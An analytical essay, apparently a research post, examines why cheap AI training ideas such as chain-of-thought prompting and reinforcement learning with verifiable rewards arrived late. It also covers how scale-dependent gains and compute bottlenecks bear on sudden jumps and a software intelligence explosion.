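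Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues more bluntly that if a trivial change would make an AI company's product ten times better, the company will make that change. An exception would be like a manufacturer that forgot for years to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it did, but only because its managers had unusually little interest in profit.

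Christiano thought ideas would continue to matter. He considered it normal for a few people at Google to halve training time after thinking about network design for a while. He also thought new ideas in deep learning were increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size. The waste from the 2020 scaling rule, a factor of 2 to 3 for Gopher, is close to that. The gains from chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning training are harder to reconcile with his view. If the estimates of ninefold and tenfold are roughly right, each was worth more than a year of growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year.

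Yudkowsky replied that investors mostly pay for more of what has already worked. In his analogy, someone who wanted to breed faster cheetahs would have envied falcons and ignored early humans, because nothing about early humans suggested speed. Humans became the fastest animals only after they had become intelligent enough to build vehicles. He also pointed to small software firms that beat much larger ones in the 1980s and 1990s, and to financial markets that reacted late to Covid.

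In one example, he argued that GPT-3 seemed to understand text so well that it must already contain most of what an excellent translator needs, but that nobody knew how to get that ability out. People might later realise that the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020 had been enough for excellent translation. The missing trick might be simple and still take 20 years to find, as with ReLU, a function that makes deep neural networks easier to train than the older sigmoid did.

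Christiano answered that if people can overlook such tricks for so long, the same should happen in ordinary commercial fields. He argued that Yudkowsky should therefore think it more likely than Christiano did that some outsider would suddenly beat Google at translation, and that they could bet on it. Yudkowsky was reluctant, because he thought the timing of such discoveries was mostly unpredictable. This makes his view hard to test, since it allows for a large missed gain at any time but gives no guidance on where to look for one.

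### Which field was crowded?

EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games with only two hours of practice on each, gave them a concrete example to argue about. The explainer *EfficientZero* notes that it did about as well as people do in that time, although its network started with random values and people bring years of experience of the world. Its average score relative to human players was about 2.7 times that of the previous best method. However, the benchmark leaves out the games that are hardest to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

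EfficientZero built on MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead using a learned internal model of the game. MuZero learned this model only from rewards and from its own choices and evaluations. EfficientZero also compared its internal prediction of the next screen with what it computed from the actual screen, which gave it much more to learn from. Beth Barnes, another researcher in the discussion, called this super obvious, said people had been talking about it since around 2018, and wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried it.

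Yudkowsky's first reaction was that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view, because DeepMind was one of the best-funded companies in AI and had put a lot of work into MuZero. Christiano replied that hardly anyone had been competing on this problem. The benchmark was about two years old, and MuZero wasn't designed for so little practice. The previous record belonged to SPR, a small academic group's method, which predicted the game's future in more detail but didn't plan ahead. Christiano said that combining the two methods should obviously help, and that academics had mostly not bothered because MuZero was hard to reproduce.

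Christiano also questioned the size of the jump. One outside guess was that EfficientZero needed about a quarter as much practice as the best version of MuZero. He estimated that the previous two years had brought perhaps fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain wasn't extraordinary. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had made a comparable effort on the same problem in 2020 and failed.

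Richard Ngo, who was also taking part, pointed out that DeepMind itself said learning from less experience was important, so it should have been trying to do it. The field was crowded if it is defined as "reinforcement learning", but not if it is defined as "learning Atari in two hours". A commenter on the debate gave a similar example. Before the Wright brothers, many people worked on flight if you count balloons and airships, but few worked on aeroplanes. After any surprise, a defender of the market argument can define the field so narrowly that almost nobody was working in it.

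The argument is useful only if someone counts the people and money devoted to a problem before the surprise. Christiano roughly ranked five areas from least to most competitive: learning Atari quickly, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He described language modelling in 2021 as still three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry. Chip sales that year were about $550 billion, which implies $55 million to $550 million a year for language modelling.

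By that standard, the market argument does little to explain why nobody popularised chain-of-thought prompting in 2020 or 2021, when few people were competing and little money was at stake. It is stronger for RLVR, because by 2024 language models were the main hope of several of the world's largest companies, each of which was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment.

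### The sequencing explanation

The sequencing explanation keeps the market argument while accepting that large, cheap gains turned up late. It has three premises:

1. The idea needs a model of at least some scale, S.
2. Such a model first existed at some date, T.
3. Developers took up the idea soon after T.

If all three are true, nobody missed much, because there was nothing to gain before T and developers lost little time afterwards.

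A single success on a model below S would disprove the first premise, as long as it used only data and tools available at the time. Failures below S are weaker evidence for it, because the researchers may have chosen bad settings or unsuitable problems. The premise also needs a definition of what counts as working. If a gain grows gradually with scale, there is no natural S, only a point at which the gain becomes large enough to justify the effort. An idea might then have been slightly useful for years before anyone noticed.

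The second premise is false if a good enough model existed earlier, even if it was private. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but had finished pretraining it in August 2022. It also matters whether T is when someone built such a model or when someone could have. OpenAI estimated that DeepMind used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, which is about half the compute used to train GPT-3 three years later.

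So in 2017 at least one company could have afforded to train a language model with nearly as much compute as GPT-3. It would have been an odd investment, because nobody had shown that language models keep improving over such a large range of compute, and the software for spreading a model across many chips was primitive. But if it would have succeeded, people missed the gain from scaling itself, and that delayed the cheap ideas that depend on scale. The usual sequencing explanation doesn't account for why the big models arrived when they did.

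A long gap between T and the idea's adoption would defeat the third premise, but some gap is normal. OpenAI took seven months to turn the pretrained GPT-4 into a product, so half a year needs no explanation, and a year or so is probably reasonable for a new training method. A gap of two years needs explaining, unless work was going on in private.

The argument that an idea had to wait for scale can be used to excuse any delay, unless someone measures the scale it needed independently of when it was adopted. If the only evidence that an idea needed a certain scale is that it was widely adopted when models reached that scale, the reasoning is circular, and it would apply equally well to an idea that everyone had ignored.

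For chain-of-thought prompting, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) suggests a way to do this. It treats the written steps c as a hidden variable between the question x and the correct answer a*. The probability of a correct answer is then

p(a* | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(a* | x, c),

summed over all the reasoning that the model might write. If this is higher than the probability of a correct direct answer, writing out the steps helps. Anyone with access to an old model can estimate both probabilities by sampling, without knowing when the idea became popular. For RLVR, they can count how often the model already succeeds.

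### Chain-of-thought prompting, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. By July, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had noticed that the model did arithmetic better when a character in the story worked through it step by step. In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell's paper on writing prompts suggested beginning the answer with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." In November 2021, Nye and colleagues at Google trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", which helped them add long numbers and predict the output of programs. Wei and colleagues published their paper on chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, 20 months after GPT-3.

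Users therefore found a crude version of the idea about two months after they got a model on which it could work. It took 20 months for someone to test the idea carefully on many tasks and models and name it.

Kojima and colleagues tested a 2022 idea, the prompt "Let's think step by step," on the original GPT-3 from 2020, which is almost exactly the test that the sequencing explanation calls for. The prompt would have helped in 2020, but a program that still fails four out of five simple word problems isn't much use to anyone, so the delay made little difference. In 2019, with GPT-2, the prompt would have been nearly useless.

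The impressive results came from later versions of GPT-3. When Kojima and colleagues tried Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 sentence on the newest of these, it raised the MultiArith score from 17.7% to 72.2%, almost as much as "Let's think step by step" did. So Reynolds and McDonell had found the right words almost a year before Wei and colleagues' paper, when the model that made those words so effective didn't exist yet.

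This idea had to come later because it needed a better-trained model, though probably one of the same size. Some of that training was instruction tuning, which is itself a cheap idea. The timing therefore depended partly on another cheap idea, and scale alone doesn't explain it.

Scratchpads fit the explanation less well. Nye and colleagues got their addition results by training models of a billion parameters or fewer on examples with the working written out. A company could have done that in 2019, when GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion parameters. The commercial gain would probably have been small, because a calculator adds long numbers better, but the result might have been a valuable clue about how to get more from language models.

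### Rewarding correct answers, 2022 to 2025

Two months after Wei and colleagues' paper, *STaR* (2022) introduced a recognisable ancestor of RLVR. The researchers started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly a twentieth of GPT-3's compute. They gave it a handful of worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for each problem in a training set. They kept the attempts that reached the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process with the improved model. In one version, they also gave the model the correct answers to problems it had got wrong, asked it to write reasoning that led to those answers, and trained it on that reasoning as if it had produced it unaided.

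These are the results on GSM8K:

| Method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 3.0 |
| Examples with written steps | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on final answers | 5.8 |
| STaR | 10.1 |
| STaR with answers given as hints | 10.7 |

GPT-J was below the threshold for chain-of-thought prompting, since writing out steps raised its score by only 0.1 points, but it could still learn from its own successes. At a success rate of 3.1%, about 40% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer if the successes were spread evenly. After training, the model solved more than three times as many problems as with the prompt alone.

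*STaR* reports 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73% for a version of GPT-3 with 30 times as many parameters. A model can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so it has plenty of correct answers to learn from, though some of the reasoning behind them will be wrong.

These results show that the first premise is false if S means the scale at which rewarding correct answers has any effect. They are weaker evidence against it if S means the scale at which the method is worth adopting. A model that solves 10.7% of school maths problems is still bad at them, and PaLM solved 56.9% with only eight worked examples. A developer with money to spend in 2022 would reasonably have concluded that bigger models were the better investment.

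Research on large models later that year poses a stronger challenge. In October 2022 Huang and colleagues at Google had the 540-billion-parameter PaLM write many solutions to each problem, took the most common answer as correct, and fine-tuned the model on the solutions that reached that answer. Its GSM8K score, with a majority vote over many answers, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. In November Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the same kind of problem, using correct final answers as feedback. This produced about as many correct answers as training with people's judgments of each step.

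So in 2022 Google and DeepMind, which had the same owner, both had large models that could learn from their own answers, and both had published results showing it. The rest of the public history is short:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes pretraining GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V3 |
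| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |

If GPT-4 was good enough for RLVR, the gap before o1 was 18 months counting from GPT-4's release, or 25 months from the end of its pretraining. Both are longer than a normal development project. But these are public dates, and OpenAI had started on related work much earlier. In May 2023 its researchers described fine-tuning GPT-4's base model to write maths solutions and training another model to score each step. The company may have spent much of the gap developing o1, in which case it adopted the idea earlier than the public dates suggest.

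R1 came out only a month after DeepSeek-V3, but this supports the third premise less than it seems to, because DeepSeek already knew that something like R1 would work. When OpenAI announced o1, it said that the model's performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Lambert lists another Chinese reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, with the same date as R1. From this quick imitation we can infer that a reasoning model took about four months to build once someone had shown it could be done, but not how long the idea had been workable.

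### The experiment that would settle it

The best evidence would come from running the R1-Zero recipe on a base model from 2020 to 2022 that was trained on its original data. If the old model learned to solve hard problems, scale wasn't the obstacle. Kojima and colleagues' tests on the original GPT-3 come close for prompting, but there doesn't seem to be a public equivalent for RLVR. The small models that Bansal and colleagues trained don't provide one, because much of their maths data came from newer language models.

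The experiment would not be especially expensive. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters on each token, 4.7 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. If R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost $202,000, training GPT-3 the same way on the same number of tokens would cost roughly $1 million. Only OpenAI has GPT-3's parameters, but researchers could use OPT-175B or BLOOM, models of about the same size that were released to researchers in 2022.

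A failure would be hard to interpret, though. GPT-3 can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the question, and a reasoning model can use several times that on one hard problem. Lambert calls the ability to handle long texts a prerequisite for advanced reasoning. That ability came partly from FlashAttention, which appeared in 2022 and made processing long texts much faster and less memory-intensive, and partly from further training on long documents, which cost DeepSeek only $238,000. If an old model failed because it couldn't handle enough tokens, RLVR did depend on later advances, but not necessarily on a larger pretraining budget.

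The experiment would also need a fair choice of problems, because an old model might improve a lot on GSM8K yet never solve an AIME problem. That result would suggest that developers in 2021 could have built a better school maths model, but it wouldn't show that they could have built o1. Given the results from GPT-J and PaLM, this outcome seems the most likely.

### What Yao and Lambert say was missing

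In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, divides reinforcement learning into three components: the algorithm, the environment in which a program acts, and the prior knowledge it starts with. For decades researchers concentrated on the algorithm. OpenAI then put great effort into environments, turning games and websites into training grounds. It beat strong players at the video game Dota, but it never came close to building a program that could use a computer in general, and what a program learned in one domain didn't transfer to others. Yao says the missing component was prior knowledge, which language pretraining turned out to provide.

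Yao tried a version of this in 2019 with CALM, a program that used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on top of GPT-2 to play text adventures. CALM needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and the training did not make it better at new ones. Yao noticed that people manage new games because they can stop and think. They might reason, for instance, that a dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest may hold a weapon. A model that can reason in words before it acts can apply what it learned in pretraining to a situation it has never seen.

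CALM is the nearest thing to RLVR on a 2019 model, but it didn't write out any reasoning, so it isn't a fair test of the modern method. It shows that pretraining at GPT-2's scale wasn't enough by itself. CALM didn't test whether GPT-2 would also have failed with written reasoning, although GPT-2's poor results with chain-of-thought prompting suggest it would have.

Yao's account partly supports the sequencing explanation, because if prior knowledge was essential, reinforcement learning for general tasks had to wait for large pretrained models. But *The Second Half* also describes "decades of detours", during which researchers cared most about the part that mattered least and ignored prior knowledge. This undermines the sequencing explanation, because it amounts to a claim that the whole field misjudged its priorities. If that's right, the compute used for AlphaGo Zero, which started from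 nothing, is a fair example of compute that could have gone into pretraining if researchers had been interested in it earlier.

Lambert, who worked on the 2024 project that gave RLVR its name, is the main source for the claim that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with the leading models of about 2024. The evidence is mostly developers' reports of their own attempts. These reports are consistent with this claim, but also with the possibility that few people made a serious attempt before 2024.

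Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives three reasons why reinforcement learning works now, and they go beyond scale: base models are good enough, the software and training recipes are stable enough for wide use, and maths and programming provide clear rewards that are hard to game. Those rewards aren't new, since people have been able to check sums and run programs for decades. Better software took time to develop, but it didn't require a frontier model.

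Lambert also points out that the methods of 2022 and 2023 either didn't scale up as well as R1's or made models better at maths or programming but worse at everything else. The 2024 project, Tülu 3, used a simple algorithm with a reward for correct answers and kept the model's general abilities. By this account, part of the delay was due to ordinary engineering. Stronger models were probably necessary for problems as hard as AIME, but neither Yao nor Lambert shows that they were sufficient, or that they were the last requirement to be met.

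### Hindsight and the cost of searching

People often underestimate how hard an idea was to find once they know it works. Reinforcement learning had a poor reputation for good reasons. Irpan (2018) describes a famous Atari program that hadn't matched the median human score after 200 million frames of play, and simple simulated robots that needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn to move. A manager who read this in 2018 would have had little reason to devote a large language model's worth of compute to reinforcement learning.

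R1-Zero's 5.3 million sampled answers don't look like an improvement on those figures, but the model got better at problems it had never seen, whereas the robots and Atari programs learned one task each. Nobody could have been sure in advance that R1-Zero's training would generalize, and CALM's failure to transfer suggested that it wouldn't.

A developer also has to choose among many ideas that look equally promising. Suppose a company has 100 cheap ideas, only one of which will work, and a proper test of each costs $1 million. If it tests them in random order, it will need about 50 tests on average to find the good one, at a cost of about $50 million. If that idea earns $30 million, the search loses money on average. Someone looking back will see only a $1 million experiment that would have earned $30 million, and will wonder why nobody ran it.

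The real search was less blind than this, because researchers had clues. Players had noticed step-by-step prompting in 2020, and trying it on a few hundred problems would have cost very little. The results from GPT-J, PaLM and DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model should have made RLVR a much higher priority by the end of 2022. High search costs are therefore a good explanation for the years before 2022 but a weaker one for the two years after.

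### Access and copying

Most people with ideas about language models couldn't try them on the best ones. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, and its customers could send prompts but couldn't apply their own reinforcement learning. Only people at Google could train PaLM. A study like *STaR* needs a model that the researchers can retrain, and GPT-J was one of the largest that outsiders could download when it came out in 2021. Open models as strong as DeepSeek-V3 came much later.

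Thousands of researchers were interested in language models in 2022, but perhaps a few hundred could train a very large one, and they had many other things to do. The date when an idea became workable therefore differed between researchers. Someone at Google may have had a suitable model for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2022, while most academics had to wait two more years.

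Either limited access or lack of scale could explain why an idea arrived late, but we would expect different people to find it in each case. If access was the obstacle, people inside the companies should have found the idea first, soon after building a suitable model, while outsiders got partial results on weaker ones. That fits the history fairly well, since o1 came from inside OpenAI and outsiders used GPT-J. If scale was the obstacle, insiders should also have tried the idea on earlier large models and failed. But the experiments on PaLM and at DeepMind succeeded, though on easy problems.

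Copying also weakens the incentive to search. Anyone can add "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, so a company that discovers it can't keep the benefit for long. A training method is easier to hide. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. A company that expects rivals to catch up will spend less on looking for cheap ideas than those ideas are worth to everyone.

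An AI company may still spend a lot on looking for ideas that competitors can copy within months. Even a short lead is valuable when customers can easily switch to the best model, and researchers also look for ideas out of curiosity or to build their reputations. Google published chain-of-thought prompting openly, which is hard to explain if its motive was to profit from that one idea.

### When a delay is a market failure

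Economists call it a market failure when people respond sensibly to their own incentives and the result is still wasteful for the group as a whole. An idea's late arrival counts as one only if the idea was feasible with the models, data and chips of the earlier date. Its total benefit must also have exceeded the cost of finding it, including the dead ends, judged by what people could have known then. And incentives must be the reason nobody found it sooner, for example because rivals would have copied it or because the people who wanted to try it had no access to a suitable model.

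In the example of the 100 ideas, the company is right not to spend $50 million on a search if it can earn only $30 million from it. If nobody else would benefit, there is no failure. But if the idea would be worth $500 million to all companies and users together, the search should have happened. It didn't because others could copy the idea, which is a market failure even though nobody made a mistake.

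In the Chinchilla case, developers missed a gain that they could have found cheaply. They would have profited from it, since they were paying for the wasted compute. Their misjudgment counts against the claim that a well-funded industry doesn't overlook easy gains, but it isn't a market failure in the strict sense, because they already had an incentive to get this right.

The delay in demonstrating chain-of-thought prompting looks mostly ordinary. The idea was feasible on GPT-3 in 2020 and cost almost nothing to test, but it helped only a little until OpenAI improved the model. The careful demonstration came soon after that. If the industry missed anything, it was perhaps a year that researchers could have spent learning to use written reasoning.

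RLVR is a more serious candidate for a missed gain, at least between late 2022 and 2024. OpenAI can plausibly say it was working on the idea for much of that time. Google is harder to excuse, because its researchers had trained PaLM on the model's own reasoning in October 2022, and it had the chips, the money and a strong reason to want a better model than OpenAI's. It released its first reasoning model, an experimental version of Gemini, in December 2024, three months after o1. The risk of copying and a lack of access to a capable model don't explain the 26 months between the two very well, because Google had the model and could have kept the method secret.

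Perhaps the researchers at Google judged that a gain of eight points on school maths wasn't worth a major project when better pretraining was improving everything at once. That would have been reasonable at the time, but it would also mean the company had a working version of the idea and didn't find out how far it could go.

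## What scale dependence implies for sudden gains and for progress at fixed compute

A delay like Google's can make the eventual improvement bigger. If the gain from an idea grows with compute, the idea helps more by the time somebody uses it, and the whole gain arrives at once. So progress may not be smooth, even if the sequencing explanation is right about when an idea became workable.

### A late idea brings a larger jump

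Suppose that a new training method gives a gain of 3 at the compute of today's largest runs, that the gain grows as C^0.2, and that compute rises fourfold a year. (Here C is the compute spent on the new method.) After three years, the largest runs use 4³ = 64 times as much compute, and the gain is 3 × 64^0.2, or about 7. Each year of delay multiplies the gain by about 1.3:

| When developers adopt the method | Immediate gain | Equivalent growth in compute |
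|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.0 | 10 months |
| In 1 year | 4.0 | 12 months |
| In 3 years | 6.9 | 17 months |
| In 5 years | 12.0 | 22 months |

A developer who adopts the method now gets a threefold gain immediately, which rises gradually to sevenfold over three years as training runs grow. A developer who waits three years gets no benefit until then, and gets the full sevenfold gain in one new model.

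In this example, developers who gain even a factor of 3 from the method have adopted it late. The method broke even when compute was 3⁵ = 243 times lower, about four years ago. If developers had adopted it then, progress would have been slightly faster every year since, without a jump. Smooth progress therefore depends on the third premise of the sequencing explanation, that developers adopt an idea soon after it starts to work.

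Some ideas would cause a jump even if nobody was late. If a method does nothing below a certain scale and gives a constant gain of 3 above it, the first developer to reach that scale gets the full gain immediately. RLVR may be partly like this, but it worked on school maths well before anyone made it work on AIME problems, so the improvement was more spread out.

### Larger gains are easier to notice

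A new method has to beat a carefully tuned version of the old one, and the first version of the new method is usually poor. If it captures only half the gain, a factor of 3 becomes 1.5, which someone might also get by adjusting a few settings, while a factor of 7 becomes 3.5, which is harder to dismiss. Forethought's more extreme example is a Transformer first invented in 2026. A badly built one might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but researchers would still notice.

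This limits how large a jump can get. If researchers reliably notice any gain above 5, the method in the example can go unused for at most about six years after it breaks even, and the jump can't be much larger than 5. Chinchilla scaling fits this argument fairly well. Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter.

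A gain goes unnoticed if nobody tries the idea on a large model. People may not return to an idea that failed on small models when larger ones become available. They can also see a gain and think it unimportant, as may have happened at Google with the eight-point improvement on school maths.

Byrnes expects a sudden jump of a different kind. He thinks people working on one approach to machine learning quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, a view he loosely associates with Christiano. He also expects a new approach to replace language models eventually, and thinks it will need little compute and no large collection of training data. People could then test ideas quickly and soon get close to the new approach's limits. The history of language models is only weak evidence for this, as Byrnes acknowledges, and the new approach is hypothetical.

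### Pools of ideas that open as compute grows

Forethought compares two pictures of where better algorithms come from. In one, researchers draw from a single pool of possible improvements, and more compute doesn't change how many there are or how much each one helps. A method that gives a gain of 3 today would give the same gain if someone found it in two years. More compute lets researchers run more experiments, but running larger ones doesn't help them find improvements.

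In the other picture, new pools of methods open up as compute grows, because some methods help only above a certain scale. Researchers gradually explore each pool as more of them get enough compute. Larger experiments also make good methods easier to identify, so researchers need less judgment to pick them. A method that gives a gain of 3 today might give a gain of 100 if researchers found it later.

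The increase from 3 to 100 is an illustration, and a gain would take years to grow that much. With compute (C) rising fourfold a year, a gain that grows as C^0.2 would take more than 12 years. A gain that grew as steeply as the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM would still take six or seven years.

Forethought thinks the second picture is closer to the history of pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of pretraining's efficiency gain, measured on a log scale, to scale-dependent changes. In an earlier version of their figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

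Almost all of that smaller gain also comes from a single event, the switch to the Transformer. With only the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues now attribute to scale-invariant improvements, a doubling would take about six years. This is a good reason to expect slower progress at fixed compute than the usual estimates imply.

But if each pool is different, the past is also a worse guide to the future. AI systems that could train models with 10³² FLOP might find many methods that don't work at 10²⁷ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that if better algorithms make capability rise more steeply with compute, they may bring much larger gains at a large fixed compute budget than at a small one.

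Forethought suspects that larger scales leave more room for improvement. The human brain is mostly a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that other primates can't, and organising 10,000 people well probably brings larger benefits than organising 10. These analogies make the idea plausible, but they don't show how many useful training methods a larger budget would make available.

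If compute stopped growing, no new pools of ideas would open, so progress would depend on how many ideas researchers had left unexplored. There might be many left if compute had grown quickly just beforehand, and progress could then stay fast for a while before it slowed.

This is less certain for RLVR than for pretraining. Forethought thinks the gain from RLVR probably grows strongly with compute but says the evidence isn't conclusive. A clean experiment would be hard to design because RLVR comes after many other stages of training that could affect the result. RLVR's main benefit may also be on problems unlike those it trains on, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

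### Could AI improve itself without more hardware?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and find methods that make them better researchers, so progress keeps accelerating without more chips.

Whether this would happen depends on the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. In the standard model, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Anson Ho of Epoch AI says that estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and contain two errors. Some are based on software becoming 3 times as efficient each year, but his best guess is 10 times, which would raise r. The estimates also include gains that came from using the same methods in larger training runs rather than from research effort, and removing those gains would lower r. He calls this dependence on larger runs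 a compute bottleneck, because rapid software progress may be hard without more training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the bottleneck with a deliberately extreme formula. The usual assumption is that capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In their alternative, it is

min(A, T) × T,

so better algorithms help only while A is below T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then rises to 1,000, capability jumps to 1,000,000. With the older algorithms, it would have reached only 100,000. A period of fixed compute could therefore slow progress while it lasted and make progress more sudden when it ended.

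They also estimate whether a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. In their model, this requires research to become at least 15% more productive with each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points, or 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the benefit per point seems to be increasing.

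The 15% threshold is based on the assumption that improving algorithms by a given proportion raises capability as much as increasing training compute by the same proportion. If the algorithmic improvement raised capability only half as much at fixed compute, the threshold would be about 31%.

Ho suggests that AI systems might get around the bottleneck by finding many scale-invariant improvements, or a few methods that help enormously at existing scales. They might also make better training data, including better problems for reinforcement learning, though the gains from data could depend on scale too. He suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. This is the market argument again, and it is not very reliable in a field that overlooked the Chinchilla correction for two years. Researchers also had less reason to look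 for such gains while compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues leave the effect of such incentives to future work.

### Running out of experiments

Compute can also limit the search for better methods, because researchers need it for experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the effective research input at OpenAI. If AI systems could increase only the other third, the returns to research, r, would be a third as large, which would put all of the paper's estimates of r below 1.

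Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines this problem with a standard economic formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the amount of intellectual work, and α, which sets the relative weight of the two, is ½. The value of ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, so when K is 1 the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ), however many AI researchers there are:

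| ρ | Maximum pace, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.15 | 102× |

A study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson thinks a maximum pace below 10× is implausible for AI research, and that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. Economic estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of 2, and they don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. More efficient algorithms also let AI systems run more experiments at a given capability level on the same chips.

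Direct evidence is scarce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well intellectual work can replace compute at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their forecasts can't be evidence against one.

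Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI systems will at some point increase effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. Ho gives about a 15% chance of a similar amount of software progress in a year. They disagree more about how strong the bottleneck is than about the final probability.

### Can small experiments find methods for large models?

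Davidson also argues that researchers may not need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Over the previous ten years, those runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could do fewer experiments of nearly that size. Algorithmic progress didn't slow, which suggests that such experiments weren't essential.

Scale dependence weakens this argument, because part of the measured progress was just the Transformer's growing advantage over older designs.

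Henry Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, replies that "small" experiments at the leading companies have become very large. They may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal some gains that outside researchers can't see. But those chips would still be available to AI systems if total compute stopped growing. Small tests also don't need to show a method's full value, as long as researchers can tell from them that the gain will grow with scale, as with the Transformer.

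Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that researchers can predict larger models' results from small ones, but only with much more care than they usually take. The team trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used the trend in loss to predict results for models with up to 268 million. They saw no reliable trend when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but their predictions were accurate when they tried 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

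They then tested whether to normalise the numbers inside a Transformer before or after each block, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Normalising before each block, which is now standard, worked better in their experiments. The comparison used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model, an amount that AI systems at a large company could easily use.

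Predictions much further beyond the data were unreliable. Normalising after each block eventually looked better at untested scales when Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own lowest possible loss, but normalising before each block continued to look better when they assumed the same lowest loss for both. They also already knew which answer the field had reached. They don't think their approach works for comparing training data, because models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities. This excludes much of what Ho thinks has driven recent progress.

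AI systems can make the familiar mistake of carrying settings over from a small model to a larger one without checking them. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that first worked on an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters. Removing Mixup, a technique that blends training images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. In a second phase, with a 22-million-parameter model, adding Mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent had kept its earlier settings and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. The second task also had 100 image categories instead of 10, so model size may not be the reason for the reversal.

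Training may reduce such mistakes. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to choose settings for experiments that need a lot of compute, based on the results of experiments that need little. Before this training, an agent justified its choices with vague references to earlier successes. The paper reports that the trained agent learned principles that carried over to larger models. But choosing settings for a known method is easier than recognising that a new method will work at a scale nobody has tried.

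Better small experiments would solve only the search problem. If AI systems with enough compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run correctly predict that a method will start to help at 10²⁸ FLOP, they still can't benefit from it.

### Caps on training compute

Some people want governments to limit the size of training runs to prevent dangerous AI. One proposed international agreement that Forethought discusses would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research on algorithms, because the proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, which would quickly weaken the cap.

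If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a training run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be as effective after five years as a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months, it would be as effective as a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 13-month figure comes from calculations at 10¹⁸ FLOP and may be wrong for a cap a million times higher. But if most efficiency gains grow with compute, a cap would hold back algorithmic progress as well as larger models, and there would be less need to restrict research.

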